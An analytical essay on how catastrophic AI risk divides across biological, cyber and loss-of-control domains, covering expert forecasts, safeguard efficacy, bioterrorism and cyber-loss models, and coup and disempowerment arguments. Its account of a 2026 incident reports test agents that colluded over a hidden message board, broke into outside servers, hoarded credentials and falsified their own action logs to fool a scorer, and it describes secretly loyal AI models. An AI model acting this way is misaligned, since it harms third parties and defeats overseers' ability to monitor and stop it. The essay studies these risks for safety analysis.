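All of these answers also date from before the AI agent break-ins of 2026. Experts answering now might well rate cyberattacks and misalignment higher.

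### What mitigation changed

With pragmatic mitigations, the largest falls were 10 points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. Three of these four are the categories closest to biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, which seems to support the idea that safeguards in those domains do the most good.

The researchers offer three possible explanations, but the study's design can't distinguish between them. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or they may have expected safeguards already under way to take effect. The falls may also be larger simply because these risks started higher.

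The percentage reductions support the third explanation. The three closest categories fell 45%, from 59.5 points to 33. The combined total for power centralisation, environmental harm, competitive dynamics and false information fell 43%, from 64.4 points to 37. The three domains' share of the total for these seven risks was 48% before mitigation and 47% after. Competitive dynamics, which isn't one of the three domains, had the largest percentage reduction, at 58%.

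So the experts did not, on average, expect mitigation to work much better in the three domains than elsewhere. In the earlier example, by contrast, safeguards reduced only the large hazards and so raised the tail's share.

Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% lie outside the biological, cyber and loss-of-control domains: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Experts expected data centres to keep using large amounts of energy, and job losses to add to existing inequalities. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that build AI are also best placed to benefit from it. The researchers argue that alignment techniques, filters and protection against model theft can reduce many risks at once, but that problems rooted in market structure need measures such as competition policy and labour protections.

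The study can't show how much targeted safeguards would achieve, because the researchers didn't ask about any particular safeguard. They described "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured a filter that blocks help with pathogens, and another a tax on data centres.

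## The biorisk forecast and how much risk targeted safeguards could remove

Unlike the Delphi study, a July 2025 forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute covers specific safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be if AI models gained certain abilities. It then asked how much a named set of safeguards would change that likelihood. The forecast therefore tests the second part of the three-domain claim, that targeted safeguards remove most of the harm.

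Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused biological event, including laboratory accidents as well as attacks, that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute found some of them through AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, where people may worry more about this risk than most biologists do.

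### The forecasts with and without safeguards

| Assumption | Experts' median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says that the superforecasters and the experts gave similar estimates of how much AI would raise the risk, and that both groups expected safeguards to nearly cancel the increase.

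TIME's article sets the 0.4% against the 1.5%, but the experts gave it for the influenza scenario, so the right comparison is with 1.25%. The share of the AI-added risk that the safeguards remove is then

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89%.

If the yearly chances stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them, compared with 3% at the baseline.

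The 89% is less precise than it looks. If the median expert had answered 0.5% instead of 0.4%, it would have been 79%. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards do not change the baseline risk, which is unlikely for a measure that works against every kind of attacker. If the safeguards would have cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2% even without AI, then AI would account for 0.2 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the AI-added risk.

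### What the safeguards do

The package has three parts, two of which apply to AI companies.

Every frontier model would have to be proprietary, meaning people could use it through the developer's service but could not download its weights. The developer could then keep its filters in place, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts.

A jailbreak is a request written to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Companies can defend against them by training models to resist them and by running blocking classifiers like Anthropic's. This protection depends on closed weights, since users can strip it from a model they have downloaded.

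**Screening of synthetic DNA orders.** Some companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them. In the scenario, major economies would legally require these companies to check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order.

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate, so it would also help against many biological attacks that don't involve AI. It would do little about pathogens stolen from a laboratory or collected from nature, or about accidents in laboratories with a legitimate reason to order the DNA.

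The 0.4% applies to the whole package, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes. The table below gives three invented ways to divide the effect between the two AI measures and DNA screening, assuming that they work independently and affect only the AI-added risk.

| AI measures alone remove | Screening alone removes | Yearly risk with both | With AI measures only | With screening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
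| 68% | 68% | 0.40% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 85% | 30% | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.97% |
| 30% | 85% | 0.40% | 0.97% | 0.44% |

All three rows fit the experts' answer equally well. But if open-weight models made the AI measures useless, the yearly risk would be 0.44% in the last row and more than twice that in the middle row.

### Whether AI already has the abilities in the forecast

AI has met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. Most experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. TIME therefore ran a headline saying that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

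A later survey casts doubt on that conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to forecast the risk for 2028, after models had passed the troubleshooting test. Their median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different, and some may not have known about the test result. But people may also overestimate how much a future test result will worry them.

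The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

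When they learned this, 26 of the 65 forecasters who took a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The result supports sceptics' earlier argument. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. Someone who knows on paper how to fix a failed experiment may still be unable to carry it out by hand.

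But Active Site's trial tested models that are now well over a year old. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biological training performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had AI help. Forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7% if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests.

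The forecasters would raise their estimates if a later trial found a large effect. Their median forecast for an outbreak rose to 0.7% assuming that a quarter of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. It rose to 1.3% assuming that half of the participants succeeded, close to the 1.25% that the first panel gave for its influenza scenario. So the forecasters seem fairly consistent about how much a big improvement in novices' skills would raise the risk, but they disagree more about whether AI will bring that improvement.

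### Whether the safeguards are in place

Some frontier models have open weights. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had scored 76.9% on a test of laboratory protocols by mid-2025, compared with 79% for human experts, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Anyone who downloaded that model still has it, so a later law requiring closed weights could limit only new models.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which protects an open model better than refusals do. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that further training may partly restore what the developer removed. It also cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may bypass safeguards built into specialised biology software.

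The large companies protect their closed models against jailbreaks, but this protection can lapse unnoticed, as it did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers for contractors.

DNA screening is also not legally required, at least in the United States. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but set no binding rules for all providers. An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Companies can screen voluntarily, and upgraded tools can catch some dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten, but a customer rejected by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

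The 89% therefore applies to a world in which AI helps novices far more than mid-2025 models did and safeguards are much stricter than they are now, so it is best read as an estimate of what governments and companies could achieve. Of the missing safeguards, DNA screening looks easier to add, because a government can regulate the companies that make DNA but can't recall a model that people have already copied.

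### Righetti's model of expected deaths

A forecast of 1.25% doesn't show how a forecaster got from a model's abilities to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the steps for one type of attacker, an individual or a group of up to five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six factors:

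expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
- *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- *O* is the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding detection.
- *R* is the share of capable people who try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
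- *D* is the average number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The AI scenario assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. Arrows mark the factors that change in this scenario.

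| | Laboratory PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could manage the practical side (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year (the product) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

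The bottom row adds up to a yearly chance of about 0.8% without the AI help and 5.7% with it. People with doctorates account for three-quarters of the risk of an attack without the help, but science graduates account for 60% with it, because there are so many of them.

Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Multiplying the annual chance of an attack by this gives an annual chance of an epidemic that rises from 0.16% to 1.1%, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% he gets from simulations that vary all the factors at once. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, he estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The increase of 12,000 deaths amounts to a loss of about $100 billion a year, at the $8.75 million per life he takes from a US government agency.

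The 12,000 may understate expected harm. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000, not 14,000. Righetti's figure is the median of his simulations, and a few very deadly ones pull the average far above it. If the results follow a log-normal curve, as skewed quantities often do, the width of his ranges implies an average about four times the median. The increase would then be nearer 50,000 expected deaths a year. The concentration share depends on averages, so calculating it from the 12,000 would understate the biological part.

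The weakest input is *R*, the share of capable people who try. Righetti found about two cases over 30 years in which people with scientific training might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Unreported plots could make the true rate much higher, and his range for people with doctorates runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million, a factor of 100. The 90% range for the estimated chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario is similarly wide, from 0.15% to 13% a year.

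Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their medians were somewhat lower than the model's, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their figures support the model less than independent estimates would. The model isn't independent of the institute's forecast either, since Righetti worked on both and used the forecast's survey answers to help set his inputs.

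A package of safeguards could reduce expected deaths so much partly because the factors are multiplied together. Halving any one factor for every group halves the expected deaths, and halving two cuts them to a quarter. Protection against jailbreaks would mainly limit *L*, and DNA screening would reduce *O*. Faster vaccines would reduce *D* and also help against natural pandemics.

Righetti assumes no new safeguards and doesn't calculate how many deaths they would prevent. If the institute's 89% reduction applied to his 12,000 added deaths a year, the package would prevent nearly 11,000 of them.

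### Fewer epidemics and fewer deaths

The institute's experts estimated how often epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people, not how many people the safeguards would save. The two can differ greatly if the deadliest attacks are the hardest to stop.

In a second scenario, Righetti assumes that AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, so a forecast that only counts epidemics would not capture most of the increase in harm.

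Safeguards could have a similarly uneven effect, preventing a larger share of epidemics than of deaths. Suppose AI added ten epidemics. Novices cause nine of them, which kill a million people each, and a skilled team causes the tenth, which kills 20 million. Safeguards that stop only the novices would prevent 90% of the epidemics but 31% of the deaths (9 million of 29 million).

These numbers are invented. A skilled team might well need an AI model or a DNA supplier that the safeguards would keep it from using, but a team at a real laboratory could pass customer checks more easily than a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the danger that AI makes experts more destructive from the danger that it helps novices, and asks developers to prepare for both. Righetti leaves out larger groups and states, and suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the biological risk.

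The 89% also depends on people's beliefs about safeguards, since nobody has measured how much safeguards reduce the risk of an epidemic. Researchers can test parts of the package, for instance by trying to jailbreak a model or by sending test orders to DNA companies. Such tests could replace some of the guesswork about *L* and *O*, but not about how many people would attempt an attack or what they would do when a safeguard stopped them.

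### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The biological result is probably a poor guide to cyber and loss-of-control risks. Someone who wants to make a virus needs physical materials, so governments can intervene through DNA companies even if every AI safeguard fails. A hacker may need only a computer and a capable model, and has no equivalent supplier. For loss of control, a forecaster would have to guess how well measures that are still being researched will work.

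Few, if any, comparable estimates exist for cyberattacks and loss of control. Righetti says attempts to turn capability tests into risk estimates have been limited so far. Calculating the 89% requires estimates of the same event's baseline risk, its risk with more capable AI, and its risk once safeguards are in place.

How much this gap matters depends on how the risk is divided. Suppose biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control each made up 30% of catastrophic AI risk, and everything else made up 10%. Safeguards that removed 89% of the biological risk would cut the total by about 27 percentage points. To halve the total, safeguards against cyberattacks and loss of control would have to remove another 23 of the 60 points those two risks make up, or 38%. If biological safeguards removed only half of the biological risk, because of open-weight models and patchy screening, safeguards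 in the other two domains would have to remove 35 points, or 58%.

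## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the size of cyber risk

Forecasts for cyberattacks and loss of control are less complete than the biological forecast, but an incident in July 2026 provides evidence about both. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to.

### What the agents did

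The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open internet access. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

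According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know the board existed.

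Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions were a main cause of the attack, but also reports that many agents kept going because of the check they expected. OpenAI's scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the hacking did not improve their scores.

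Neither account describes agents trying to hurt anyone. But some agents began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, whether or not their own tasks required them. People worried about loss of control have long predicted this behaviour. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and expect that this introduced some errors. They did not examine whether the agents they were studying would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters more for catastrophic risk than the motive does.

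### A cyberattack and a loss of control at once

The incident was both a cyberattack, because the agents broke into another company's servers, and a failure of control, because they did it against their instructions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, about 11 days after the attack's message board appeared, so the incident wasn't a loss of control in the full sense, which requires that people cannot correct or stop the systems.

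If a single event can be both a cyber catastrophe and a loss-of-control catastrophe, the two risks are not independent. Suppose each has a 4% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 0.16%, and adding the two figures to get 8% would be nearly right for the chance of at least one. But if three-quarters of loss-of-control catastrophes were also cyber catastrophes, the overlap would be 3% and the chance of at least one would be 5%. If all other hazards had a separate 4% chance, counting the overlap twice would make the risk look more concentrated than it is, giving the two domains 67% of the total instead of 56%.

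In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned of an especially bad form of this overlap, in which hacking skill combined with long-range autonomy could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Unlike most hazards, this one could disable the protection against the others, because a company that can't see what its models are doing can't tell whether they are helping someone make a pathogen.

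The July agents did this to a small extent. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators had to use the same transcripts to find out what had happened.

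### What the incident implies for targeted safeguards

The break-in involved risk domains that companies had already named, which supports the case for targeted safeguards. OpenAI tracked cyber capabilities and had long-range autonomy on its research list. Its safeguards might also have worked if it had used them. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software controls could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That second result may be too favorable, since OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

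Naming the risk didn't contain it, though. OpenAI already monitored much of its other work in this way before July, but not these evaluations.

The incident is also weak evidence about where most of the risk lies. Companies run many hacking tests with safeguards turned down, so accidents will happen in those tests even if the greater danger is elsewhere. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar accident in August, when a model in development hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly. A gradual loss of human influence over institutions would not trigger a security alert, so nobody would investigate it as they would a break-in.

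OpenAI's framework also has no category for groups of agents, and so doesn't cover part of what happened. Agents adopted one another's goals, and one that had hesitated over an unauthorised action went ahead after another agent told it to. The Delphi study had a separate category for multi-agent risks, so an analyst using its list could place part of the incident outside the three domains.

### What cyberattacks cost

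*Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), by Kamile Lukosiute, John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the research centre GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses bear another $200 billion in losses and response costs, and extra spending on defence accounts for the remaining $100 billion. The FBI's total for 2024 was $16.6 billion, but it covers only reported losses, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

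If AI raised the $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year, about the same as the AI-added loss from epidemics in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. Much of the cost of cybercrime, however, comes from separate frauds and thefts that are not catastrophic alone, and California's single-incident rule would exclude them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert commented that attacks involving AI already do more damage each year than the study's threshold for catastrophe. If every expert had added up the year's attacks in this way, the average probability for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100% instead of 21%.

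Single large attacks are a better test of whether cyber risk is catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, modelled worms that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or lock data. They estimate that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and about $10 billion respectively, and that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. Both attacks used rare, powerful hacking tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. They asked how much the danger would grow if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use publicly downloadable AI models that had no safeguards to develop tools of that quality within three months.

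Their model splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage they would cause. With the AI help, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Under the AI scenario, respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimates of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. They had read an earlier version of the report, so their answers are not an independent check on the model.

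The median superforecaster expected AI to provide this much help by 2029, and the median expert by 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at this kind of work than earlier models. The median respondent thought that closed models with safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders a four-month head start, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Neither estimated reduction comes close to the one biosecurity experts forecast, in which a package of safeguards would remove about 89% of the added risk.

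Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculated the expected loss in each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, then estimated how these factors would change as AI models scored better on hacking tests. In their model, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios.

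Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and a language model simulating experts supplied the AI estimates for the rest. In the scenario that both covered, the humans expected much larger increases than the model did, and their estimates became more heavy-tailed as AI improved. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. They also favoured kinds of attack that were already common, so their scenarios are a poor guide to unprecedented attacks.

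### Large losses and few deaths

These models measure harm in dollars rather than deaths, but the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used for bioterrorism allows a rough comparison. At that value, a worm that caused $100 billion in damage would be as bad as about 11,000 deaths. The average epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion, or more than 200 times the damage from the worm.

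The yearly figures are closer, but the bioterrorism figure is still higher. AI adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the worm model and about $100 billion in the bioterrorism model. The two models assume different advances in AI, and worms are only one kind of cyberattack, so the true gap could be much smaller. Even so, the published estimates give little reason to rank cyberattacks equally with biological weapons as a direct cause of catastrophic harm.

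An attack on essential services might kill more people than one that destroys data. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 GovAI paper, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Attackers would need to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets, and the states that may already be able to do this have reason to fear retaliation. Van der Merwe concludes that any AI able to help less skilled attackers do it would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, although a $10 billion attack looks considerably easier.

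### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, before publishing its full account of the break-in, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. "Critical" is the higher of the two cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the finding was preliminary and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

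OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all uses of it as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and Astra, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

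This is probably the clearest case of a named risk category changing what a company does. But the protection also depends on other developers. Anterola and colleagues point out that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a threshold equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical", and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber category. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities seen in the break-in.

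### A catastrophe in itself or a route to one

People who see cyber risk as catastrophic in itself point to society's dependence on networks. In a post that Scientific American quoted, researchers who had built an experimental AI-driven worm called the risk enormous because water, food, energy, finance and health care all depend on networked computers. In 2022, ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. If that growth continues, models based on past attacks will underestimate the worst future ones.

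The usual reply is that people can rebuild computer systems, whereas nobody can recall a virus that is spreading between people. This is persuasive for most attacks, but less so for a long power or water outage, because people would die before engineers restored service.

Others think cyberattacks matter mainly because they could lead to worse catastrophes. An attacker could steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards, or an AI system could hack the computers used to monitor it. One expert in the Delphi study said that stealing a model costs far less than training one.

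On this view, the share of catastrophic risk that comes directly from cyberattacks understates the value of preventing them. Suppose loss of control accounts for 6 points of catastrophic risk, biological weapons for 5, direct cyber catastrophes for 1, and everything else for 3. Direct cyber catastrophes then make up only 7% of the total. But if half of the loss-of-control risk and a fifth of the biological risk depended on a cyberattack, perfect cyber defences would remove 5 of the 15 points, or a third. The real gain would be smaller, since defences are never perfect and some attackers would find another route.

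In this example, the three domains make up 80% of the risk whether an analyst treats cyber as a cause or a route, because the catastrophes it leads to are already counted in the other two. If cyberattacks also set off wars, the share would again depend on whether the analyst counted those wars under cyber or under war.

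## Power concentration, gradual disempowerment and war as risks outside the three domains

War is one of several large hazards that have no domain of their own among the three. There are also well-developed arguments for two others, a seizure of power by a few people who control advanced AI and a gradual loss of human influence without any such seizure. The size of these hazards matters for the claim that the long tail of risks outside the three domains adds up to little. A government can reasonably leave most of the tail alone if it consists of hundreds of small hazards, but if one or two large ones make up most of it, the government can add those to its list of priorities.

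### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

Until now, nobody has been able to rule alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep working, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a hardline coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

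Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for this cooperation:

1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey that person alone. Once machines do the work of soldiers and officials, no human refusal can stop a coup.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains models to serve that person while appearing to serve their users. The models pass security tests, the armed forces deploy them, and they act later.
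3. **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have far stronger AI than anyone else. They use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking until they are powerful enough to take over.

The first route requires a largely automated army, which no country has. The third route might require only a big enough lead over everyone else, so it could happen sooner.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army would be an attractive target for hackers, because they could take control of it rather than just disable it. It also describes an economic route, in which the leading companies or countries make a temporary advantage permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in their favour.

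Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against using models for coups, check models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier so that no single secretly loyal model could control the whole army.

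*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to treating concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The coup argument gives a good explanation of why correction would fail, since it depends largely on people who might refuse to cooperate, and AI would replace them. The argument is less complete on how the harm becomes catastrophic. A coup in one country might kill few people, and foreign rivals might contain the new regime. The harm would be global only if the country were strong enough to dominate others or the regime's methods spread.

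Whether these risks count as catastrophic also depends on the threshold. For Ord, a bloodless coup that led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. It wouldn't count as one in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which measures catastrophes by deaths, and California's law would probably exclude it if the plotters supervised their AI systems throughout.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

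Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system plans a rebellion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need humans to spread them.
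2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in those roles fall behind, so competition pushes the others to replace them.
4. As institutions come to depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them. Votes, strikes and boycotts also lose force.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, for example, and a culture that admires AI makes it easier to hand over more decisions.
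6. Eventually people can't recover their influence, even if most of them want to.

States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent for the fourth step. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them. But such governments still need people to staff their police forces and ministries, and AI could remove that need as well.

Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome an existential catastrophe because the loss would be permanent. People might also die in large numbers if they could no longer earn a living and no institution had a strong reason to support them.

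### Would anyone still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the coup argument, raises the most detailed objections. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power.

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to these owners. Even if AI systems earn wages, competition from newly made copies may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax what is left. Humans would still have the money, although inequality among them could be extreme.

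Defenders reply that people keep their property only as long as the state protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without human jobs, the same loss might leave them with nothing. Owners may also have only nominal control over their wealth, just as the British king has little say in how the government spends the taxes collected in his name.

Davidson makes a similar point about culture. Even if AI systems produce most films, news and arguments, humans with money would still choose what to consume. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. The reply is that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it influences what consumers want.

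The dispute about the state is harder to settle. Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask truthful assistants where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to change course if they were on track to lose power. Defenders of the disempowerment argument answer that the leaders of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it. Leaders might also see the danger but fail to agree on how to share the burden of slowing down, or accept a lifetime of wealth in exchange for losing control later.

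Much of the history of kings losing their power while keeping their titles involved revolutions, executions and threats of more. That history seems to support the defenders, but it is at least as good a precedent for an open seizure of power, after which other rulers give way peacefully.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved technical alignment are a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Davidson spent only a couple of days on the notes containing this guess and had already argued for one of the two larger risks.

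Even if the guess is right, the long tail remains. Scenarios that depend on misaligned AI might belong under loss of control, but those that leave a small elite in charge count as power concentration, which also lies outside the three domains. Davidson calls this a different mechanism from a coup because the elite need not try to seize power; ordinary competition could take it away from everyone else.

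Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that would worsen gradual disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People form movements, politicians change sides, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. A society that drifted into powerlessness without serious opposition would be unlike most societies in history.

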